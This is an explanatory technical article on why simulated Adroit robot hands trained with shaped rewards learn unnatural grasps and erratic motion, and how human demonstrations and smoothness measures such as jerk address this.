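# Unnatural hand motions under shaped rewards in dexterous manipulation, and their correction with human demonstrations

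## The Adroit hand, its four tasks and how policies learn them

In robotics, dexterous manipulation means handling objects with a multi-fingered hand, such as picking them up, turning them between the fingers, or using them as tools. It is hard to program directly because a hand has many joints and touches an object at many points at once, and the forces change abruptly whenever a contact forms or breaks. Reinforcement learning is an alternative in which a program tries out movements, usually in a simulator, and gradually shifts towards those that a reward function scores higher.

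A reward accounts for how a hand moves only if its designer includes that, so a trained hand can complete its task in ways no person would choose. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a simulated five-fingered hand trained on four tasks. The hand learned the tasks from detailed, manually designed rewards, but its grasps were odd and its finger movements erratic. Adding a few demonstrations (recordings of successful performances, mostly by people) made the motion look more natural, with posture, grasp and smoothness closer to a person's.

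### The hand and its simulator

Adroit is a roughly human-shaped robot hand, and the study used a simulated version with 24 degrees of freedom, or directions in which its joints can move independently. The first, middle and ring fingers have four each. One swings the finger sideways at the knuckle, one bends it there, and the other two bend it at the middle joint and near the tip. The little finger has the same four plus a fifth inside the palm, which lets the outer edge of the hand fold inwards. The thumb also has five, with two at its base, two at its knuckle and one near the tip. The last two are in the wrist, which moves side to side and up and down.

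The hand's joint ranges are close to human ones. According to *Adroit Relocate*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the current version of one of the tasks, the knuckles swing about 25 degrees to either side, and each bending joint of the four fingers closes from straight to a little over 90 degrees. The extra palm joint bends up to 40 degrees.

The Adroit hand is less human in how its fingertips can bend. It is a version of the commercial Shadow Hand, whose standard simulated model has motors for only 20 of its 24 joints. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reach* page, a tendon couples each fingertip joint to the joint below it, much as in a person, so the tip never bends further than the middle of the finger. The Adroit model has a separate actuator for every joint. A policy can therefore command a fingertip to bend to a right angle while the middle joint stays straight,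 which most people cannot do with their own fingers. This design makes some unnatural postures possible whatever the reward.

The actuators use position control. At each time step, the hand receives a target angle for every joint, and each actuator pushes its joint towards that angle. An attempt in the study lasted two seconds, which at the current version's 200 steps per attempt works out to a new set of targets every hundredth of a second. The interface doesn't require consecutive targets to be similar, so a policy can move a finger back and forth as fast as the actuator can follow.

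Rajeswaran and colleagues simulated the hand and its tasks in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move when they touch, slide and collide. They modelled the physical hand's geometry, dynamics and sensors in some detail, including dry friction in the joints and fingertips that resist an object's twisting and rolling as well as its sliding. MuJoCo can also simulate touch sensing, but they left it out for simplicity. The policies control the hand using its joint angles and the exact position and orientation of the object and the target, which a real robot would have to estimate from cameras or other sensors. They did not run any of the policies on a physical hand.

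Three of the four tasks add arm joints because a hand on a fixed wrist cannot change position. Relocating a ball adds the most, with three sliding joints that move the hand and three that rotate it, which brings the number of commands per step to 30.

### Four tasks

In the relocation task, the hand picks up a blue ball from a table and carries it to a green target. The simulator places both at random for each attempt. In the current version, the ball starts within a 30 by 45 centimetre area and the target is in the air above the table, so the hand must lift the ball to reach it. The attempt succeeds when the ball is within a small fixed distance of the target.

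The pen task has no arm, and the base of the hand is fixed. The pen starts in the palm, and the fingers have to turn it until it points the same way as a target pen. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the targets as covering all configurations, but the current version is narrower. According to the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Pen*, the simulator draws two of the target's three rotation angles at random, each within about 57 degrees of neutral. In this version, an attempt succeeds when the pen is within 7.5 centimetres of the target position and points within about 18 degrees of the target direction (given as a dot product above 0.95). The policy commands only 24 joints and does not have to fetch anything, but the fingers must keep letting go of the pen and catching it again without dropping it.

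To open the door, the hand must turn a latch and then swing the door until it touches a stopper at the far end. The latch has heavy friction, and a constant torque holds the door shut. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door* lists the latch's angle among the policy's inputs, but the policy must learn through contact that turning the latch frees the door. The door's position varies by up to ten centimetres in each direction. The policy outputs 28 commands, four of them for arm joints.

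In the hammer task, the hand picks up a hammer and drives a nail into a board. The nail's friction can absorb up to 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object, so a gentle push does not move it. The task is complete when the whole length of the nail is inside the board. According to the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hammer* page, the board's height varies randomly within a 15-centimetre range, and the hand has two arm joints, for 26 commands in all. The initial grasp affects the later steps more in this task than in the other three. A grip that lifts the hammer well may be useless for swinging it, and Rajeswaran and colleagues note that the hand may have to adjust its hold along the way.

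The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains open-source tools for reinforcement learning, rebuilt the tasks for its Gymnasium-Robotics library in January 2023 and noted in its *Release Notes* that their configuration is not identical to the originals. The ranges above are from the library, so they may differ in detail from those used for the 2017 policies. Version 1.4.1 of the library dates from July 2025, according to *gymnasium-robotics* on the package index piwheels. Researchers still use the tasks as a benchmark in 2026. *OGPO* (2026) covers all four, *GIRL* (2026) and *V-Simba* (2026) use the door, hammer and pen tasks, and *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) uses the hammer and relocation tasks.

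### How a policy learns

A policy is the function that maps what the robot senses to its next action. For the relocation task, it takes 39 numbers (the 30 joint positions, plus the offsets between palm, ball and target) and produces 30 target joint positions. The function is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters, $\theta$.

The quantity that learning tries to raise is the return, the total reward over an attempt, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Rajeswaran and colleagues write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ as

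$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

The policy is deliberately a little random. The network outputs a value for each joint, and the program adds noise before sending the command. This noise is the only source of new behaviour in the basic method. Sometimes it makes a finger close slightly earlier than it otherwise would, the attempt goes better than usual, and the program learns from it.

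A policy gradient method turns such accidents into improvement. It runs a batch of attempts, records each situation $s$ that came up and the action $a$ that the policy took there, and averages over all the recorded steps:

$$g = \operatorname{mean}_{(s,a)}\left[\hat{A}(s,a)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The factor with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The factor $\hat{A}$, called the advantage, is an estimate of how much more return followed from that action than the policy usually gets from that situation. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it did better than usual and less likely if it did worse. The program then runs a new batch with the updated policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a variant, the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that the policy's behaviour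 changes by a controlled amount, regardless of how sensitive it is to particular parameters.

The rewards enter this calculation only through $\hat{A}$, and they are its only representation of what the designer wants. If two ways of gripping a hammer lead to the same return, the gradient does not favor the one a carpenter would use. The grip the policy learns depends on where it started and which grip it happened to find first through random exploration.

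### Why success alone taught almost nothing

The most obvious reward is a sparse one, which depends only on whether the hand has completed the task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hand* page, the sparse versions of the tasks in today's library give the hand 10 for achieving the goal and −0.1 otherwise. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat this kind of reward as the ideal case. Its appeal is that the designer only has to define success.

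They tried it with two algorithms, the natural policy gradient and DDPG. DDPG, which was popular in robotics at the time, learns to predict each action's return and adjusts the policy accordingly. On relocation, the door and the hammer, policies that started from scratch never succeeded and so never learned. The table shows how much training the natural policy gradient needed to reach a 90 per cent success rate. One iteration is a batch of 200 two-second attempts, and the hours are the time a real robot would need for the same number of attempts.

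| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate the ball | never | 880 iterations (98 hours) |
| Hammer the nail | never | 448 iterations (50 hours) |
| Open the door | never | 146 iterations (16.2 hours) |
| Turn the pen | 2,900 iterations (322 hours) | 864 iterations (96 hours) |

The formula for $g$ explains the failures. If all 200 attempts in a batch fail, they earn the same return, so the advantages are zero apart from estimation error and the update carries no information about the task. The next batch comes from essentially the same policy and fails in the same way.

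Learning therefore depends on the noise producing a first success by luck, which is very unlikely in a task with several stages. Suppose random movement brought the hand to the ball in one attempt out of a hundred, closed a firm grip in one out of a hundred of those, and carried the ball to the target in one out of a hundred of those. These figures are invented and probably generous, but they would still give only one success in a million attempts, or one in every 5,000 iterations, and a single success would not make the policy reliable. A grip also needs several fingers to bend together, but the noise treats each joint separately. Because the noise is fresh at every step, it mostly cancels out over a second, so the arm trembles around its starting pose and hardly travels.

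The pen task is the exception, most likely because the pen starts in the palm. The hand doesn't have to reach for it or pick it up, and some targets are close enough to the starting position that random finger movement will occasionally satisfy the test. Even so, learning took more than three times as long as with a more informative reward.

The remedy is a dense reward, which gives graded feedback at every step. In a simple example from the Farama Foundation, a robot arm has to move its gripper to a point. The sparse reward depends on whether the gripper is within five centimetres of the point. The dense reward is the negative of the remaining distance, so any movement toward the point scores slightly better than staying put, and the policy can learn even from its first random attempts.

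A reward based on a single distance is not enough for the Adroit tasks. A reward for bringing the ball closer to the target is dense in form, but it doesn't change until the hand has moved the ball, which is the hard part. The designer has to add a term that rewards moving the palm towards the ball, probably another for lifting the ball, and then decide how much weight to give each term. The result is a shaped reward, a dense reward whose terms and bonuses a designer wrote to guide learning towards the task. These terms break the designer's own idea of how to do the task into measurable steps.

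With shaped rewards, the natural policy gradient reached 90 per cent success on all four tasks (right-hand column), while DDPG still failed to learn successful policies after considerable tuning. Rajeswaran and colleagues call the shaping careful and laborious, but without demonstrations they found no other way to start learning the ball, door and hammer tasks.

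## What the shaped rewards pay for and what they leave open

All four shaped rewards have the same structure. At every step, the simulator measures a few distances, angles or speeds, multiplies each by a weight, and adds fixed bonuses once the object passes certain thresholds. None of the formulas has a term for how the fingers hold the object. Only the hammer and door rewards penalize speed, and the penalty is small.

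The reward formulas below follow the Farama Foundation's documentation of the current tasks. Rajeswaran and colleagues published another version, with some different weights and thresholds, in supplementary notes to the 2017 paper. The documentation doesn't make clear whether a larger bonus replaces a smaller one or adds to it, so the formulas below add them, as the supplementary notes do.

### The four formulas

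In each formula, $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. When the vector is the difference between two positions, its length is the distance between them in metres. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

For relocation, $p$ is the position of the palm, $b$ the ball, $g$ the target, and $z_b$ the ball's height:

$$\begin{aligned} r_{\text{relocate}} = {} & -0.1\lVert p-b\rVert + \mathbf{1}[z_b>0.04]\left(1 - 0.5\lVert p-g\rVert - 0.5\lVert b-g\rVert\right) \\ & + 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[\lVert b-g\rVert<0.1] + 20\cdot\mathbf{1}[\lVert b-g\rVert<0.05] \end{aligned}$$

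While the ball is on the table and away from the target, only the first term matters, so the reward improves as the palm approaches the ball. Once the ball is more than four centimetres up, the distances to the target start to count. The two bonuses then dwarf everything else. For a typical attempt, the formula gives these values:

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Palm 40 cm from the ball, ball on the table | −0.040 |
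| Palm 8 cm from the ball, ball on the table | −0.008 |
| Ball in the air, ball and palm both 25 cm from the target | 0.742 |
| Ball 8 cm from the target, palm 10 cm from it | 10.902 |
| Ball 4 cm from the target, palm 9 cm from it | 30.927 |

No reward term covers the grasp, which happens between the second and third rows. The reward is the same whether the fingers are open or closed until the ball leaves the table. The first grip that lifts the ball raises the reward from about zero to about 0.74 per step, and later updates build on that grip.

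The pen reward depends on the pen's position $x$ and the direction $u$ in which it points, compared with the target's position $x_g$ and direction $u_g$. The dot product $u \cdot u_g$ is 1 when the directions match, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite:

$$\begin{aligned} r_{\text{pen}} = {} & -0.1\lVert x-x_g\rVert + u\cdot u_g - 5\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_x<0.075] \\ & + \mathbf{1}[\lVert x-x_g\rVert<0.075]\left(10\cdot\mathbf{1}[u\cdot u_g>0.9] + 50\cdot\mathbf{1}[u\cdot u_g>0.95]\right) \end{aligned}$$

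The first bonus applies when the pen is within about 26 degrees of the target direction and the second within about 18 degrees, so the reward is about 61 per step when the pen is well aligned. The penalty of 5 applies when the hand drops the pen and it falls below a height of 7.5 centimetres.

For the door, $h$ is the position of the handle, $\theta$ the angle of the hinge in radians, $\theta_{\text{open}}$ its value when the door is open, and $\dot q$ the list of all joint velocities:

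$$\begin{aligned} r_{\text{door}} = {} & -0.1\lVert p-h\rVert - 0.1(\theta-\theta_{\text{open}})^2 - 0.00001\lVert\dot q\rVert \\ & + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\theta>0.2] + 8\cdot\mathbf{1}[\theta>1.0] + 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[\theta>1.35] \end{aligned}$$

The bonuses start at about 11, 57 and 77 degrees, and a wide-open door earns all 20 points.

For the hammer, $m$ is the position of the hammer, $k$ its head, $n$ the head of the nail and $w$ the point on the board where the nail head should end up:

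$$\begin{aligned} r_{\text{hammer}} = {} & -0.1\lVert p-m\rVert - \lVert k-n\rVert - 10\lVert n-w\rVert - 0.01\lVert\dot q\rVert \\ & + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_m>0.04] + 25\cdot\mathbf{1}[\lVert n-w\rVert<0.02] + 75\cdot\mathbf{1}[\lVert n-w\rVert<0.01] \end{aligned}$$

With the hammer in the air and the nail fully in, the bonuses add up to 102 per step.

The two versions differ as follows:

| Task | Term | Farama Foundation | Rajeswaran and colleagues |
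|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate | Weight on ball-to-target distance | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Pen | Weight on distance | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pen | First bonus requires the right position | yes | no |
| Pen | Height below which the pen counts as dropped | 7.5 cm | 15 cm |
| Door | Weight on palm-to-handle distance | 0.1 | 1 |
| Door | Hinge error | squared | not squared |
| Door | Angle for the bonus of 2 | 0.2 rad | 1.2 rad |
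| Door | Weight on joint velocity | 0.00001 | no such term |
| Hammer | Palm's distance measured to | hammer | nail |
| Hammer | Weight on distance from hammer head to nail | 1 | no such term |
| Hammer | Weight on joint velocity | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Hammer | Nail distance for the bonus of 75 | 1 cm | 10 cm |

At least one of these is probably a misprint. Rajeswaran and colleagues count the hammer task as a success when the nail is within one centimetre of its final position, so a bonus of 75 at ten centimetres makes little sense. Checking the task code would settle the rest, and according to *hand_dapg*, the study's code page, it is in a separate repository called mj_envs. The differences matter little for naturalness, because neither version rewards any particular finger posture.

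### What a grip and a fast movement are worth

The calculations here and in the next part come from the formulas. They are not measurements of trained policies.

Take the last row of the relocation table. The palm is 8 centimetres from the ball and 9 from the target, and the ball is 4 centimetres from the target:

$$1 - 0.1(0.08) - 0.5(0.09) - 0.5(0.04) + 10 + 20 = 30.927$$

With the smaller weight in the supplementary notes, the total is 30.947. With either weight, the reward depends only on the positions of the palm and ball, so it is the same whether the hand encloses the ball with the thumb opposite the fingers or wedges it between the ring and little fingers with the index finger pointing up. Moving the palm two centimetres further from both the ball and the target lowers the reward by only 0.012.

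The hammer reward penalizes speed, but only slightly. Suppose the joint velocities have a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 20. If all 26 joints of the arm and hand turned equally fast and nothing else moved, each would turn at about 225 degrees per second, enough to close a finger joint completely in 0.4 seconds. The penalty would be $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$ per step, compared with bonuses of 102. With the weight given in the supplementary notes, it would be 2, which is still only about 2 per cent of the bonuses.

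In the door task, the penalty for the same speed is 0.0002 per step. The documentation describes the penalty as a norm, but velocity penalties often use the square. If the code uses the square here, the penalty rises to 0.004, compared with bonuses of 20.

Rajeswaran and colleagues normalise each update in a way that cancels the reward's overall scale, so multiplying the whole reward by a constant would not help. The effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the other reward terms.

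Because the penalty uses the norm, extra finger movement also adds little to it when the rest of the hand is already moving. If the other joints have a norm of 20, a finger joint twitching at 4 radians per second raises the norm to $\sqrt{20^2+4^2} \approx 20.4$, which adds 0.004 to the penalty. The same twitch would add ten times as much if nothing else were moving. The penalty also depends only on joint speed, so it is the same for a finger that closes steadily and one that trembles at the same speed. A person would notice the difference mostly as jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, and neither version has a term for jerk.

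### Why the bonuses favour haste

In relocation, hammering and door opening, an attempt continues after the hand completes the task, and the bonuses are added at every remaining step, so finishing earlier increases the total reward. In relocation, holding the ball at the target earns about 30 more per step than holding it elsewhere. Arriving five steps (a twentieth of a second) earlier therefore adds roughly 150 to the total before discounting.

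Rewarding every step after the ball reaches the target can make a risky movement worthwhile. Suppose a careful policy always gets the ball to the target at step 100 of 200 and then receives a reward of 30 per step, or 3,000 in total. A faster policy arrives at step 95 and receives 3,150, but sometimes drops the ball and receives nothing. The faster policy has the higher expected return as long as it drops the ball in less than 4.8 per cent of attempts. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold rises to about 7.5 per cent, because discounting reduces the value of later steps more.

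The hammer task's speed penalty is too small to prevent hasty motion. Moving at a velocity norm of 20 for an entire attempt subtracts 40 from the reward, while driving the nail in one step earlier adds 100. With the weight given in the supplementary notes, the penalty is 400, which finishing four steps earlier offsets. The relocation task has no penalty for speed, acceleration or force, so only the strength of the actuators and the risk of losing the ball limit how fast the hand moves.

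Fast motion can be natural, but people generally speed up and slow down gradually. These rewards encourage this only when it helps the hand keep hold of the object.

The pen reward has different problems. According to the Farama Foundation, an attempt at this task ends as soon as the pen matches the target. If the code works this way, the policy can earn more reward by not finishing. Holding the pen at the right position but 20 degrees from the target direction earns about 10.9 per step, so six steps earn more than the one-time reward of about 61 for success. There is no such rule in the supplementary notes, so it may not have affected the 2017 policies.

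Their version is also flawed, because the bonus of 10 does not depend on the pen's position. If a dropped pen lands within 26 degrees of the target direction, the policy receives more than 5 per step even after the penalty for dropping it, but it receives less than 1 for holding the pen securely at a larger angle.

### Motions that earn the same reward

These examples have a common cause, underspecification, in which a reward ranks several behaviours equally although the designer does not. To state it formally, let $\phi(s)$ be the list of quantities that the reward depends on in situation $s$. For relocation,

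$$\phi(s) = \left(\lVert p-b\rVert,\; z_b,\; \lVert p-g\rVert,\; \lVert b-g\rVert\right)$$

and the reward is some function $f$ of these four numbers, $r(s) = f(\phi(s))$. Now take two attempts of the same length that pass through situations $s_0, s_1, \ldots$ and $s'_0, s'_1, \ldots$ respectively. Then

$$\phi(s_t) = \phi(s'_t) \text{ for every } t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s'_t)$$

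All motions with the same $\phi$ at every step have the same return, even if they differ in other ways. For the hammer and door tasks, $\phi$ must also include the norm of the joint velocities, but many different movements have the same norm.

The relocation policy receives 39 numbers, while the reward uses four. The six arm joints and two wrist joints determine where the palm is. The other 22 joints, all in the fingers and thumb, affect the reward only by moving the ball. Some part of the hand has to support the ball, which limits how these joints can move but does not determine which fingers support it or what the others do meanwhile.

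An exact tie is rare in practice, but a near tie has almost the same effect. If the three distances in two attempts never differ by more than a centimetre, and the ball crosses each threshold at the same step, the rewards differ by at most

$$(0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) \times 0.01 = 0.011$$

per step. Over a full attempt, that adds up to 2.2, less than a tenth of what the hand earns in a single step at the target. The program estimates the advantages from a limited number of noisy attempts, so it is unlikely to pick up such a small difference.

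This argument applies to individual motions, but learning raises a policy's expected return over many attempts, each with a different starting position and different noise. A loose grip will drop the ball more often than a firm one, so the reward favours the firm one. If human grips are more secure than the alternatives, the reward favours them indirectly. Equally reliable grips still earn the same expected return, and the Adroit hand may well have reliable grips that no person would use.

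Underspecification can also explain why fingers that do nothing useful still move. When a finger never touches the object and the reward doesn't penalize speed, the average update to its movement is zero. But each update is estimated from a finite batch, so it is never exactly zero, and the finger's behaviour can drift. The same neural network also controls all the joints, so an update that improves the thumb may change how the little finger moves. The reward doesn't correct either change unless it interferes with the task.

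A sparse reward would constrain the hand's motion even less. The sparse relocation reward in the study consists of the two bonuses, so it depends only on the distance between ball and target. Motions that earn the same shaped reward also earn the same sparse reward, as do many that the shaped reward distinguishes, including motions with the palm in completely different places. For the hammer task, Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that the sparse reward depends only on the nail's position, not on the hammer or the hand. If the hand could drive the nail in with its knuckles, it would earn the same reward as it would with the hammer.

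Yet the more natural-looking policies trained with demonstrations used these sparse rewards, so the improvement can't have come from a more specific reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute it to the demonstrations.

### Guidance that leaves the ranking unchanged

A designer might try to fix this by adding guidance towards human-like postures. Whether this works depends on the form of the guidance, and there is a theorem about that.

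Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when a designer can add a shaping reward without changing which policies are optimal, meaning which have the highest expected return. Their answer uses a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state. For example, the potential could be higher the closer the palm is to the ball. In the notation of *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, the added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

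$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The policy gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it when it moves back. Adding up these rewards over a long attempt, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy has no influence on that. The shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. (For attempts of fixed length, the potential must be zero at the end, or a term for the final state is left over.)

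Suppose the potential measures how closely the fingers' pose resembles a human grasp. The hand gains reward for moving into such a grasp but loses it later, so a natural and an unnatural motion that were equally good before shaping remain equally good with it. Because potential-based shaping preserves the whole set of optimal policies, it cannot single out the natural ones.

Potential-based shaping can still affect learning. Some algorithms learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return that follows from it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for these algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as starting with different Q-values. A potential that favors human-like motion could therefore steer such an algorithm towards one of several solutions with equal return, but this isn't guaranteed.

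This shaping would help the natural policy gradient even less. The advantage is the return after an action minus the average return from that state, and the potential changes both by $-\Phi(s)$, so the advantage stays the same. The shaping could therefore affect the updates only through errors in estimating the advantage.

The Adroit rewards are not potential-based. A hand that keeps the ball still at the target receives 30 per step. Under potential-based shaping, staying in one state gives a reward of $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ equals 30 only if the potential of that state is −3,000. Moving the ball there from a state with zero potential would then give a reward of −2,970, and no Adroit reward includes such a penalty. The distance penalties don't fit either, because they apply at every step while the palm is away from the ball, whereas potential-based shaping would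 reward only the change in distance.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added reward may change which policies are optimal. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to this cause. For example, if the hand were rewarded for each movement towards the ball but not penalised for moving away, it could get more reward by going back and forth than by picking the ball up. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. By definition, none of these changes can break a tie between two optimal motions.

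To favour natural motion, a designer therefore has to change the ranking deliberately, for instance by penalising jerk. The Adroit rewards were not limited to the safe form, so the theory did not rule out such a term. But adding one risks the failures that Ng and colleagues describe. If the penalty is large enough to stop the fingers from trembling, leaving the ball on the table might earn more reward than moving it.

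### Three explanations of unnatural motion

The reward formulas show which motions receive the same reward, but not why a particular trained hand moved oddly. There are at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

A policy trained with a shaped reward may move the hand unnaturally for several reasons. The reward may not distinguish natural from unnatural motion, and the policy settled on an unnatural one by chance. The remedy is then to add information about the motion, through the reward or in some other way. The reward may instead favour unnatural motion, for example because its bonuses encourage haste. In that case, the designer has to change the terms responsible, since more training would only make the problem worse. It is also possible that a natural motion would receive more reward, but the optimizer never found it. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that policies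 for hand manipulation often get stuck in poor solutions, because contacts keep changing and progress is uneven. Better exploration, such as noise that moves several joints together, might then be enough.

The most direct test is to score a natural motion with the same shaped reward and compare its return with the learned policy's. It would also help to repeat the training with different random seeds, and to take a policy that already moves naturally and continue training it with the shaped reward alone.

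| Explanation | Return of the natural motion | Repeated training | Training from a natural start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward doesn't distinguish them | about the same | motions vary, returns are similar | motion drifts in no particular direction |
| The reward favours unnatural motion | lower | the same odd features recur | motion becomes less natural as the return rises |
| The optimizer stopped too early | higher | runs with higher returns look more natural | motion stays natural and keeps its higher return |

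A human demonstration recorded in virtual reality may earn a lower return than the learned policy only because the person moves more slowly. If the demonstration reaches the target 50 steps later, it loses about 1,500 points, even if its grip is just as good. Because the reward is a sum, one can compare the two motions term by term to see how much of the gap comes from timing. One can also speed up the demonstration and score it again. If the gap disappears, the reward favours faster motion but does not favour either grip.

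Similar grips across repeated training runs are weaker evidence that the reward favors those grips. Every run starts with the same joint angles and the same kind of noise, so the runs may arrive at similar grips even if many others would earn the same reward.

Another useful test is to run the learned policy without its exploration noise. If the trembling disappears, the noise caused it, and neither the reward nor a poor solution is needed to explain it.

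More than one explanation can apply to the same hand. The first explanation seems the most likely for an odd but reliable grip, because the reward formulas contain nothing about the fingers. The second has more support for hurried movement, at least in the three tasks where the bonuses continue after success. The formulas can't show how often the optimizer missed a better solution. According to *hand_dapg*, the repository includes the human demonstrations, so other researchers could replay them and calculate their shaped returns. They would probably have to retrain the policies with shaped rewards for comparison.

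## The motions that resulted and how naturalness is measured

Rajeswaran and colleagues show the unnatural motion of their reward-only policies in four stills and a video. In the first still, the hand picks up the ball with its fingers in a position they call socially unacceptable in the caption, presumably because it looks like a rude gesture. Two stills show odd grasps of the hammer, and the last shows the wrist moving unnaturally to unlatch the door. In the text, they call the learned behaviour erratic, noisy and not human-like.

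The finger position is unsurprising because the reward has no term for a finger that isn't holding the ball. The other captions are too brief to show exactly what went wrong. The door motion may look unnatural because people usually turn a handle by rotating the forearm, whereas Adroit's two wrist joints only swing the hand sideways and up and down. A policy that pushes the latch with those joints would look strange even if it worked every time.

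The stills are good evidence that the shaped rewards permit unnatural motion, since a single successful attempt with an odd grasp is enough to prove it. They are much weaker evidence of how common such motion was. None of them shows the pen task, and Rajeswaran and colleagues chose them to illustrate a problem. They write that the quality of movement is hard to quantify, and they report no count of odd grasps, no smoothness measurements and no ratings by outside viewers. In *DexMV*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the same simulated hand on other tasks. They also state that hands trained only with reinforcement learning behave unnaturally, but they don't measure it either.

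Policies trained without demonstrations can also develop humanlike motions. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a policy that OpenAI trained in simulation, without demonstrations, and then ran on a physical Shadow hand. The policy learned to turn an object within the hand using gravity and finger gaiting, in which some fingers hold the object while others move to a new grip. According to OpenAI's slides, the reward contained no prior knowledge about such behaviour. Unlike a person, however, the hand preferred the little finger to the index or middle finger for precision grasps, perhaps because its little finger has an extra joint, as Adroit's does. This grasp may be sensible for the hand even though it looks odd to a person.

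The human-like strategies probably emerged partly because OpenAI varied friction and many other physical properties during training. A grip that works at only one level of friction then earns little reward, so the variation rules out many strange motions without any reward for naturalness. The Adroit policies were trained without this variation, and as a result they did poorly when Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the ball.

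### Changing the ball

The researchers tested the relocation policy, which had trained with a ball of one size and mass, on balls of other sizes and masses. The policy had overfitted to the original ball and could not handle the others. A policy trained with DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), which starts by imitating demonstrations and then continues with reinforcement learning, was significantly more robust in the same test. The results are in a figure, and the text gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

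The way the actuators work suggests why a policy might fail like this. A finger's grip force depends on the gap between the angle it receives as a target and the angle at which the ball stops it. If the ball is smaller, the same targets leave a smaller gap and the grip weakens. A heavier ball needs more force to begin with. Suppose two opposing fingers each press with force $N$ and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$. They can hold a mass $m$ as long as

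$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A policy that squeezes 20 per cent harder than the training ball requires will drop a ball that is 25 per cent heavier. The reward gives it no reason to leave a larger margin, because the training ball never gets heavier.

To make the policy more robust, Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained with many different balls. With the shaped reward alone, the policy failed to learn the varied set in about the time it had needed to master a single ball. DAPG did learn it, and the resulting policy was even more robust. That first failure may reflect the limited training time. OpenAI's policy learned under varied conditions without any demonstrations, but according to the slides its training ran on 6,000 processor cores and eight graphics processors. The task and the algorithm were different, so this doesn't prove that a longer run would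 have worked for Adroit, but it casts doubt on whether demonstrations are necessary for robustness.

Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute DAPG's robustness to the human strategies in the demonstrations. This is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of those strategies from other differences. The DAPG policy also had a sparse reward and a different starting point, and it reached 90 per cent success after 52 iterations instead of 880, so it may have had less time to specialise in one ball. A better control would be to train DAPG on demonstrations that work reliably but don't look human. The pen task came close to this. Its demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because people found the task hard to demonstrate in virtual reality without a sense of touch. But the study tested robustness only on relocation.

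No one checked whether the more natural-looking policies within each group were also more robust. Checking this would require a score for naturalness.

### Measuring smoothness

Erratic movement is easier to measure than an odd grasp. The usual starting point is jerk. Its link to human movement comes from Flash and Hogan's 1985 study of arm movements, which Qin and colleagues cite. In the Flash and Hogan model, a person who reaches from one point to another in time $T$ moves the hand along the path that minimises

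$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \left(\dddot{x}^2 + \dddot{y}^2\right) dt$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the hand's coordinates and three dots mark the third time derivative, which is the jerk. Minimising this integral requires the sixth derivative of each coordinate to be zero, so each coordinate is a fifth-degree polynomial in time. If the hand is at rest at both ends, with zero velocity and acceleration, the polynomial is

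$$x(t) = x_0 + (x_1 - x_0)\left(10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5\right), \qquad \tau = t/T$$

In the minimum-jerk model of reaching, the hand's speed rises smoothly, peaks halfway at 1.875 times its average, and falls in the same way. Qin and colleagues apply the principle to individual finger joints when they turn human videos into robot motion. They expect low jerk to make the robot move more naturally and to reduce position errors and wear. But the model describes the path of the whole hand during a reach, so applying it to fingers that are holding something is an extrapolation.

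If a finger joint closes by 1 radian (57 degrees) along this curve, its jerk is $(60 - 360\tau + 360\tau^2)/T^3$, and the integral of the squared jerk is $720/T^5$. The last row of the table adds a tremble of 0.02 radians (about one degree) at ten cycles per second.

| Motion | Peak jerk (rad/s³) | Integral of squared jerk (rad²/s⁵) | Log dimensionless jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing in 1 second | 60 | 720 | −5.3 |
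| Closing in 0.5 seconds | 480 | 23,040 | −5.3 |
| Closing in 0.5 seconds with a tremble | about 5,200 | about 6.1 million | −10.4 |

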